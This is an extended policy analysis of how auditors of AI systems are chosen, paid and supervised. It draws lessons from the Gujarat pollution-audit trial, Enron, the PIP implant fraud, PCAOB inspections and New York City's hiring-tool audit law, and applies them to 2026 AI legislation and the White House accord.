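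The sponsors rely on licences instead. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives it a good reason to report what it finds. But revoking a licence does not compensate anyone, and it may not deter a small firm that could close and reopen under another name. Capping damages at perhaps ten times the fee would keep the work insurable while still holding careless verifiers liable.

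## Who chooses and pays the auditor

The FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke a careless verifier's licence, but the developer would still decide which verifier to hire. Most other AI checks work the same way. An Illinois developer will choose and pay its auditor, a New York employer hires its own bias auditor, and a European company that needs a notified body can apply to whichever one it prefers. A company that dislikes the result can hire someone else next time.

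### How the conflict affects an audit

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $300,000 a year from a client and hopes to keep the client for ten more years, for a total of $3 million. If a critical report makes the client 40 percentage points more likely to leave, it costs the firm an average of $1.2 million in lost profit. A soft report might have a 2 per cent chance of causing a scandal that costs the firm $20 million, or $400,000 on average. The soft report is therefore more profitable unless the chance of a scandal exceeds 6 per cent.

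An auditor can produce a favourable report without lying. If a hiring tool selects women at 73 per cent of the rate for men, the employer could offer a contract that covers only applicants who finished an online test, among whom the gap is smaller. Or the auditor could examine all applicants and write that the ratio "may merit continued attention".

The employer could also choose an auditor for its leniency. For example, before signing, it might ask three firms how they would treat a ratio whose confidence interval includes 0.80, and hire the one that would call it a pass. Outsiders can rarely prove that an employer has done this. X replaced FTI after a critical audit under the Digital Services Act, but it may have had other reasons.

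Consulting makes an auditor's conflict of interest worse. An audit firm that also sells advice to the client has more to lose from a critical report, and it may have to review its own work. Desai, whose company sells AI assurance, warns that an evaluator's objectivity is questionable if the evaluator helped design the controls under review.

Working for free solves only part of the problem. METR reviewed the Hugging Face attack unpaid, but it did not want to discourage future invitations, and this affected some of its drafting.

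### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether changing who chooses and pays auditors makes them more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

Under the rules, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

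Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. A random draw left 240 plants under the usual system and placed 233 under a reformed one, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
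- A central pool of money paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

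Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the usual system. Auditors had reported only 7 per cent of plants under that system as over the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59 per cent over it.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
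| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

The last row is the difference between the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit and the share that re-checks found to be within it. The reform cut this difference by about four-fifths.

Plants in both groups knew the audit dates in advance, so even if they ran their filters harder on those days, this would not explain why the reformed system produced such different reports.

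Better auditors might also have preferred the reformed system because it paid more, so Duflo and colleagues looked at audit firms that worked under both systems at once, as 15 of the 34 did in the second year. These firms reported more violations at the plants where the reformed rules applied. The psychologist Max Bazerman and others had argued earlier that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Perhaps nobody can be perfectly impartial, but the Gujarat auditors became much more accurate when their incentives changed.

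About six months after the last audits, plants under the reformed system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. Part of the gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the usual system, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

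The reason seems to be how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. The plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, which risked the most from an honest report.

### What the experiment can tell us about AI

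Every plant under the reformed system got all the changes, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor whose work was not re-checked could take a bribe on top of the higher fee, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors were not assigned at random.

The evidence on the bonuses is weaker. Reported pollution under the reformed system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began at the start of the second year, so the bonuses probably helped. But auditors in that group had already reported higher readings during the first year, so the bonuses cannot explain the whole increase. A legislature that copied only part of the system, such as the random assignment, could not count on the same results.

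The re-checks are the hardest part to copy for a company-wide AI audit. A second engineer can measure the same chimney with the same instrument, but two competent auditors can disagree about whether a developer "substantially complied" with its framework. A bonus for agreeing with the re-checker might lead auditors to guess the re-checker's opinion. Tests of a single system are much closer to the Gujarat case, because a second firm could recalculate the hiring tool's impact ratio from the same records in a few days.

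Gujarat's audit market was also different, with dozens of audit firms and hundreds of similar plants, whereas only a few organisations can examine the most advanced AI developers. With fewer auditors, each has a more visible reputation to protect, which should help. Duflo and colleagues accept this, but add that American experience suggests even very concentrated markets need a regulator to oversee them. They also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when a client takes a long time to understand, as an AI developer surely does.

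Finally, honest reports reduced pollution because the regulator could shut a plant down. Illinois can impose only modest fines, so more honest audits there may have less effect.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accountancy firms. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other services.

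Andersen's partners knew the Enron account was risky. In February 2001 they discussed whether to keep the client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. The next month, after Enron complained, the firm stopped Carl Bass, one of its accounting experts, from advising on the audit. Bass had objected to some of Enron's methods.

Fear of losing its reputation, the usual defence of letting clients pay their auditors, is not enough to keep a firm honest, because individual partners' interests can differ from the firm's. Enron paid Andersen $52 million, little more than half of 1 per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue, but the partners who ran the account and dealt with Enron had far more to gain from keeping it than the average Andersen partner. The scandal destroyed the firm. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice after its staff had shredded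 Enron documents, and by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, hardly any of the firm was left.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It bars auditors of public companies from selling those clients most kinds of consulting, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, must appoint the auditor and set its pay. The lead partner must hand over to a colleague after five years, and an audit firm cannot take on a client whose finance chief worked on that client's audit in the previous year. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but that Congress did not adopt the idea.

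The company therefore still pays the auditor, and its directors still choose it. Congress created a public inspector of audit firms at the same time as the independence rules, so any later improvement in audits is poor evidence that the rules alone worked. The Enron case is better evidence of how the conflict of interest works than of how to fix it.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the later commitments list as SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document calls for four layers of control: safeguards during training and use, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator,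 and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three layers.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the dates that Stan lists. By December 31, 2026 each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

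Awkwardly, the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will presumably check. Unless a suitable board committee already exists, managers will probably choose the auditor before the independent directors first meet. Congress stopped managers from choosing the auditors of company accounts after Enron.

Desai points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could apparently keep its promise with a two-week review by the consultants who designed its safeguards. To the public, this would look the same as a review by a demanding evaluator with full access.

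As of early December, none of the six companies appears to have named its auditor or published contract terms. The terms will matter more than the name, especially who inside the company can dismiss the auditor, how long the appointment lasts, and what else the auditor sells to the company.

### Other ways to choose and pay

Brundage and colleagues want researchers and policymakers to "urgently" explore other payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients. Half of the remedies in the table leave the auditee both choosing and paying the auditor.

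| Remedy | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Where something similar exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | A regulator, or a lottery | The auditee or a fund | The Gujarat trial |
| Pooled levy | Whoever runs the fund | All auditees together | FINRA, which its member brokers fund |
| Fixed terms and rotation | The auditee | The auditee | Company accounts in the EU |
| Ban on consulting | The auditee | The auditee | Company accounts in the US |
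| Disclosure | The auditee | The auditee | US notices of a change of auditor |
| Payment by insurers | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | Inspection of industrial boilers |

*Assignment* stops a company from shopping for a lenient auditor, because the company doesn't choose. But it gives power to whoever does the assigning, and an administration that disliked a company could send it a hostile auditor. A lottery would prevent that, provided somebody trustworthy decides which firms enter it. If only three firms are qualified, however, one may already work for the company's main rival and another may have advised the company itself, so the lottery would have only one eligible firm.

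Under a *pooled levy*, an auditor's income doesn't depend on the client's satisfaction. If six developers each paid $1.5 million a year, the fund could buy six audits at $1 million each and have $3 million left for a second team to repeat parts of them. It could also keep paying an auditor after an unwelcome finding, which was one of the requests in the open letter on embedded evaluators. However, an industry that controls the fund can set its budget too low. The Gujarat study doesn't show how to prevent this, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool and the plants paid nothing into it.

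*Fixed terms* protect an auditor from dismissal, and if the client cannot renew the term, the auditor has less to gain from leniency. *Rotation* gives auditors another reason to be careful, since the next firm may discover what they missed. The EU requires most listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions. But every new auditor has to learn the client's business. In 2003 nearly all the largest American accountancy firms told Congress's audit office that a first-year audit would cost over 20 per cent more than later ones. An AI developer would also have to show its secrets to another set of outsiders with each change. And rotation does little by itself, since Gujarat had a three-year limit throughout the years of false readings.

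A *ban on consulting* stops auditors from reviewing their own work and makes each client less valuable to them, but it would not have removed Enron's $25 million audit fee. Firms that earn more from advice may also give up auditing, in a field that already has few experts. Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction, which would temporarily bar some of those experts from work they do well.

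*Disclosure* costs almost nothing. American public companies must announce a change of auditor within four business days and describe any recent disagreements with the previous auditor. A similar rule for AI would have required X to say whether it had disagreed with FTI. But disclosure leaves the incentive in place and relies on readers to react. A customer who learns that all the available auditors have ties to their clients can do little about it.

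*Insurers* lose money if an auditor misses a fault, so they have a reason to pay for accurate work. American insurers have inspected the boilers they cover since the 1860s. Research on credit ratings, cited by Duflo and colleagues, offers some related evidence. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

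However, an insurer cares only about losses it has to cover. If a policy pays at most $500 million and a disaster costs $5 billion, the insurer bears a tenth of the damage and will want to spend less on prevention than the full damage would justify. It has no reason to look for harms that rarely lead to claims, such as a hiring tool that quietly rejects qualified women. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks entirely. A developer that can choose its insurer could also pick a lenient one.

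The right choice depends on how easily someone can repeat the audit. Many firms could test hiring tools, and a second firm can cheaply check the results, so a city like New York could try the full Gujarat package of random assignment, a central fund, re-checks and bonuses. The six companies in the accord have too few possible auditors for that, and no law yet makes them pay into a fund. But each company could have its independent directors appoint the auditor for a single term of perhaps three years, forbid the auditor to sell it anything else, and promise to publish the reasons for any early dismissal. These terms don't need legislation, so they could go into the contracts the companies have promised to sign by December 31.

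## Who checks the auditors

Good contract terms make it easier for an auditor to be honest, but they don't guarantee honesty or competence. Governments therefore supervise auditors through public registers, accreditation and inspections of finished audits.

| Control | What the supervisor looks at | What it can catch | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Forms the auditor fills in, and complaints | Unregistered auditors, missing disclosures, repeated complaints | A careless audit that pleases the client |
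| Accreditation | The auditor's staff and procedures, and a few of its audits | Unqualified staff, ties to clients | Poor work when the accreditor is not watching |
| Inspection | The evidence behind reports already issued | Conclusions without enough evidence | Faults in audits that nobody selected |

### California's register

Two California laws on AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813, were completed on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open an online register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 (enacted text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. This is an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A firm that tests a chatbot by attacking it, only to inform its developer, would probably not have to register.

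Auditors must disclose the California laws under which they work, any accreditations, and their standard operating procedure, with trade secrets blacked out. The procedure must list the standards they apply and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. After each audit, they must give the client a report covering the results, suggested remedies and limitations, including anything in scope that they did not assess. They must keep the supporting documents for ten years.

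The law also forbids auditors to review their own work or to audit a client if another tie, apart from a normal fee, would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. People who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the client in the previous 12 months may not take part. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have extended that ban for 12 months after the audit, but the final text does not.

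Licensed accountants must register too, but they satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. This spares accountants from having to follow two sets of standards, but a board that normally deals with bookkeeping may struggle to judge whether an accountant tested a hiring tool properly.

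The agency can investigate complaints. It can also remove an auditor from the register, after giving written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Because unregistered audits are banned, removal would end that part of the auditor's business in California.

The register is weaker than the state licensing process that Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says the two laws create. Applicants do not have to pass an examination, the law provides for no routine inspections, and audit reports go to the client instead of the agency. If an auditor approves a hiring tool after testing it only on applicants who finished an online test, the employer is satisfied and the rejected applicants never see the report. The person most likely to complain is a colleague of the auditor, so the law's protection for audit-firm employees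 who report misconduct may be its most useful clause.

SB 813 adds a higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation. By January 1, 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating auditors who have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. It must consider their technical staff, their methods and how they manage conflicts of interest. These organisations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after misleading reports or lapses in cybersecurity. No company has to hire such an organisation. In a lawsuit, an audit under an approved standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

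In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a version of SB 813 that would have had a seven-member commission write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for advanced safety. The final law, narrowed late in the session, contains neither the commission nor its standards. AB 1405 only requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist, so two registered auditors could test the same tool against different criteria and both comply with the law.

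Virginia considered a licensing scheme for verification organisations. According to the Virginia Public Access Project (2026), the original HB 797 would have had the state's information technology agency issue the licences, with help from an advisory board. The version in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) instead ordered a legislative commission to study the idea and report by November 1, 2026. If the commission favours a framework for these organisations, it must also consider whether licensing is feasible and which agency could run it.

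### How accreditation works

Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, such as DAkkS in Germany. Britain has UKAS, while several accreditors compete in the United States.

To be accredited to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI inside an organisation, a certifier sends the accreditor its procedures, staff qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules. The accreditor's assessors visit the certifier's office, interview staff and read some client files to see how it reached its decisions. They then watch the certifier's team audit a client on site, which accreditors call *witnessing*. If the team accepts a risk assessment without asking who wrote it, for example, the assessors record a fault, and the certifier has to correct it before it can be accredited. Accreditation runs in cycles of up to five years, with further assessments at least every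 two years.

The assessors' criteria come mainly from two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of all kinds of management system and bars them from selling management-system consultancy. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI. The certifier must show that its teams understand how AI systems are built and used, what can go wrong with them, and how to judge a client's assessment of those systems' effects on people. It must also allow enough time for each audit, with more for larger and more complicated clients. These requirements make it harder for a certifier to give a company with 30 AI systems a one-day audit by someone who knows only information security.

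Certification without accreditation is generally legal, so a firm that no accreditor has assessed can still sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. To check for accreditation, a customer has to look for the accreditor's mark and confirm it with the accreditor, which many will not do.

An accreditor's assessors watch only a handful of a certifier's audits, out of perhaps several hundred, and the certifier knows when they are watching and can send its best team. The certifier also pays the accreditor's fees, although in the EU it cannot choose a more lenient accreditor in its own country. Accreditors from other countries check the national accreditors through peer evaluation, which should catch a badly run one but is several steps removed from any single client's AI system.

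### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. For years it filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system and examined its design file.

TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and gave notice each time, according to the facts before the EU's Court of Justice. They never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits. The German authorities responsible for supervising TÜV Rheinland did not uncover the fraud either. French inspectors found it in March 2010, after reports that too many implants were rupturing.

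Comparing PIP's purchases of approved medical gel with its implant sales would have shown that something was wrong, because the purchases were far too small. To illustrate with invented figures, 100,000 implants containing 300 grams of gel each need 30 tonnes, so a company that sells that many but buys only 8 tonnes of approved gel must be using something else for the rest. An AI auditor who compares a developer's list of models with its use of computing power does the same kind of check.

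The courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was responsible. The company said PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the old device rules gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but that a body with evidence of a possible problem had to take every step needed to fulfil its duties. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one patient's claim that year, but held in 2020 that patients can in principle sue a notified body that neglects its duties. In France, a commercial court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court disagreed in 2015. France's highest court overturned the appeal court's decision, and a Paris appeal court found negligence in 2021.

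The 2017 ruling shows that any supervision of auditors is limited by the criteria they audit against. A supervisor who compared TÜV Rheinland's files with the rules might have found no fault, because the rules did not clearly require the check that mattered. Better supervision would have helped only if the criteria had also been better.

The EU changed both how notified bodies for medical devices are supervised and how they inspect manufacturers. Since 2013, experts from the European Commission and other member states have joined national authorities when they assess these bodies. The current device rules require notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of its products. The AI Act's procedure for biometric systems requires periodic audits but not unannounced visits, so the maker of the stadium program could know every date in advance,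 as PIP did.

### Inspecting finished audits

After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States. It is a private non-profit body, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its budget. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

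Inspectors choose most of the audits they review because those audits look risky, and some at random. They usually concentrate on the hardest parts of an audit, such as checking a bank's estimate of how many loans will go bad. They question the audit team and read its *working papers*, which record the team's evidence and reasoning. The most serious finding is that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the client's accounts, though the accounts themselves may still be correct.

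The board publishes these findings, but at first withholds its criticisms of how a firm manages the quality of its audits. It publishes those criticisms only if the firm does not fix the problems within 12 months. On September 1, it published the criticisms it had withheld from two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026).

The board must keep secret which audits it plans to inspect. KPMG, one of the four largest accountancy firms, hired former board employees who helped it obtain confidential lists of those audits. Staff then reworked the papers for some of them. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating in internal training exams.

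Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* and Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* give the share of inspected audits with this most serious fault at the four largest firms:

| Inspection year | Audits with too little evidence |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
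| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The next two largest firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34 and 33 per cent in 2025. Across all inspected firms, the rate was 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Auditors of brokerage firms did worse, with faults in 66 per cent of the audits inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

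The drop to 8 per cent is hard to interpret. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calculates that if the underlying rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a fall this large only about once in 14,000 times. So something changed, but it could have been the audits, the inspectors' methods or the board's attitude.

The choice of which audits to inspect could by itself have a large effect on the rate of serious faults found. Suppose 30 per cent of risky audits and 5 per cent of routine ones have serious faults. The overall rate is 25 per cent if four-fifths of the inspected audits are risky, but 10 per cent if only a fifth are, even though no auditor has improved. Nobody has shown that the board changed its selection in this way, but a reader cannot rule it out from the rate alone.

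The improvement is probably partly real, but it would be unwise to treat all of it as better auditing. Ellis (2026) reports that the board has had its leadership replaced and its budget cut in the past year. In 2025 the House of Representatives also voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, though the Senate dropped the plan. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that regulators around the world found slightly more faulty audits in 2025 than in 2024. On the other hand, the American rate of faulty audits had already started falling in 2024, before the change of leadership, and the firms had had several years to respond to bad results.

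The board still inspects and penalises auditors. Its penalties in audit cases came to $17.6 million in 2025, half the 2024 total but above the average of the previous five years, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. Its new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, plans to revamp the inspections, according to Cohn's *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (2026).

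### Whether inspection improves audits

Deficiency rates cannot settle this question because the inspectors themselves produce them, so researchers have looked for other measures. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in countries that let the American board inspect them with auditors in countries that refused. He found that auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. These differences were not present before the inspections began.

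This is fairly strong evidence, because the comparison does not depend on the inspectors' opinions. Countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways, but that would not easily explain why the gap appeared only afterwards. The auditors also seem to have responded to the possibility of inspection, so a board may improve audits it never examines.

Inspection can also drive out weak firms. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors left the American market after the post-Enron reforms, and that they tended to do worse work than those that stayed. The United States had plenty of accountants to replace them. In a field with only a few capable AI auditors, losing two or three could leave some developers with nobody to hire.

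The published reports are less useful to customers. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in 2010 that companies did not seem to use the board's reports to judge audit quality when choosing an auditor. The Center for Audit Quality also warns in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspection findings are not a full assessment of a firm. The centre represents the audit industry, but it is right, because inspectors see a small and deliberately unrepresentative sample of audits.

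### Reports without an audit

Some auditors barely examine anything. In May 2024 the SEC accused BF Borgers, an American accountancy firm, of a "massive fraud" that affected more than 1,500 company filings. The SEC said staff had copied old working papers, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and to stop auditing listed companies.

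BF Borgers's registration with the accounting board gave its clients' investors false comfort. The board's inspectors had already found serious deficiencies in the firm's work, but it kept signing audit reports until the SEC acted. An oversight body needs to be able to suspend an auditor quickly as well as find bad audits.

In March 2026, TechCrunch reported an anonymous writer's allegations about the kind of security reports that AI companies routinely show to customers. The writer accused Delve, an American start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence, including records of board meetings that never happened, and of preparing conclusions for audit firms that simply approved them. Delve denied the accusations and said that independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports.

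Whatever the truth about Delve, a supervisor could look for this type of fraud with little effort by comparing an auditor's reports. An auditor who really examined 200 companies should have found different problems at different ones. If 195 of the reports have the same wording and list no exceptions, the supervisor should ask for the working papers. The supervisor can make this comparison only if it receives all the reports, which California's agency will not receive.

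### An oversight board for AI auditors

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three colleagues, proposes a board to oversee algorithm auditors, modelled partly on the accounting board. The board would register auditors, receive every audit report, and select some audits for inspection without telling the auditor in advance. It would then publish its findings and could fine, suspend or exclude auditors.

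For a hiring tool, inspectors could recalculate the impact ratio from the auditor's records and check which applicants the auditor had left out. For a developer's yearly audit, they could check who chose the sample of releases and whether the minutes supported the finding that a safety committee had reviewed the releases. They would need to judge only whether the auditor had enough evidence for what it wrote, not whether the developer was safe.

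The earlier example of an audit firm's incentives shows how much inspection might achieve. A critical report cost the firm an average of $1.2 million in lost profit, while a soft one carried a 2 per cent chance of a scandal costing $20 million. Suppose a board also inspects one audit in 20, always recognises a soft report, and imposes penalties that cost the firm the same $20 million:

- chance of exposure = 1 − (0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9%
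- average cost of a soft report = 0.069 × $20 million ≈ $1.4 million

The honest report is now more profitable. But if inspectors recognise only half of the soft reports, the average cost falls to about $0.9 million and the firm gains by being lenient. The board would then have to inspect about one audit in 12. With small fines, no realistic number of inspections would be enough.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to checking AI auditors than to checking financial auditors. The accounting board can usually find the evidence in the auditor's files. Because the Illinois law lets a developer restrict its auditor's notes and copies, an inspector visiting the auditor's office a year later might find little evidence there. The board would need a right to see the evidence at the developer's premises. The FRONTIER Act would come closer, since it would give federal officials access to verifiers' supporting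 material.

How a board chooses audits to inspect also depends on how many there are. If there were hundreds of bias audits, it could inspect a sample, but with perhaps half a dozen leading developers, it could inspect at least part of every company-wide audit. It would then not have to worry about auditors guessing which audits it would select. It would still need inspectors who understand the most advanced models and have no ties to the few organisations that audit them.

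Neither Illinois nor California has given anyone this job yet. As a smaller step, California could require auditors to send each report to the agency in confidence. The agency could then compare reports from the same auditor and investigate suspicious ones without waiting for a complaint. It can already adopt regulations "reasonably necessary" to carry out AB 1405, though auditors might argue that a duty to file every report needs a new law.

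## Finding those who do not comply

An oversight board can inspect only audits that took place. An employer that ignores its duty to have a hiring tool audited has no auditor and no report, so supervising auditors will never expose it. Someone has to look for employers that lack a required report.

A regulator can wait for complaints, which is cheap but depends on people noticing that something is wrong. It can sample products in use and test them, which also reaches companies that nobody has complained about. Or it can demand a report from everyone the law might cover so that it knows whom to check, although a company willing to skip an audit may also lie in its report.

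### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024). Its Local Law 144 covers tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer using such a tool must commission a yearly independent audit that reports impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, post a summary of the audit on its website, and tell candidates that it will use the tool.

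The law sets no minimum ratio, so no tool can fail the audit. An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate for men complies once it has posted the figure, though it may then face a discrimination claim. Penalties are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. One violation at the top rate would cost $547,500 over a year, but Wright and colleagues note that the law does not specify whether each tool, applicant or job advertisement counts separately.

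In practice, the employer decides whether the law covers its tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three situations in which the law applies: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement.

Suppose two employers buy the same program. The first gives the program's score 40 per cent of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 30 per cent each. It needs an audit because the score outweighs every other criterion. The second gives the score and the interview 50 per cent each. The program has more influence there, but the score does not outweigh the interview, so this employer can conclude that it needs no audit if it never uses the score to overrule anyone.

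New York City first proposed to cover most AI hiring tools and then narrowed the definition, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). Ben Fichter, whose company has audited tools for a few dozen vendors, said many employers argue that their tool falls outside the law because it does not entirely replace human decisions. These employers misread the definition, which also covers tools that carry the most weight in a decision, but no official routinely checks their claims.

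### The search for 391 employers' audits

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Wright and colleagues had drawn the employers at random from a list mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

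Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

It would be easy to conclude that about 95 per cent of these employers were breaking the law, but Wright and colleagues explain why the search cannot show this. An employer with nothing on its website may:

- use no automated tool
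- use one without knowing about the law
- have decided that the law does not cover its tool
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit that it prefers to hide
- send its notices to applicants by email or post
- have put the documents somewhere hard to find

Outsiders cannot distinguish an employer that uses no tool, which is legal, from one that breaks the law by hiding the audit of a covered tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied, but not calculate what share of covered employers did not. Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, so the law can change an employer's behaviour without producing an audit.

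The published audits may also overrepresent favourable results. Only 9 of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.80, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that threshold. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer with a poor result has good reason to keep it private, because posting it could help a rejected applicant sue.

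The number of published audits stayed small. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find 44 public reports, which covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

### The State Comptroller's review

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of its first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective".

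The department had relied mainly on complaints, and it received two, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found one reason for the low number when they tried to complain through 311, the city's hotline. DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of their test calls never reached the department. In one case, the person who answered told the caller to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

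A better hotline would probably help only a little, because rejected applicants seldom know about the software, let alone whether the employer gave the software's score more weight than the interview. Complaints are therefore likely to be rare whether most employers obey the law or ignore it.

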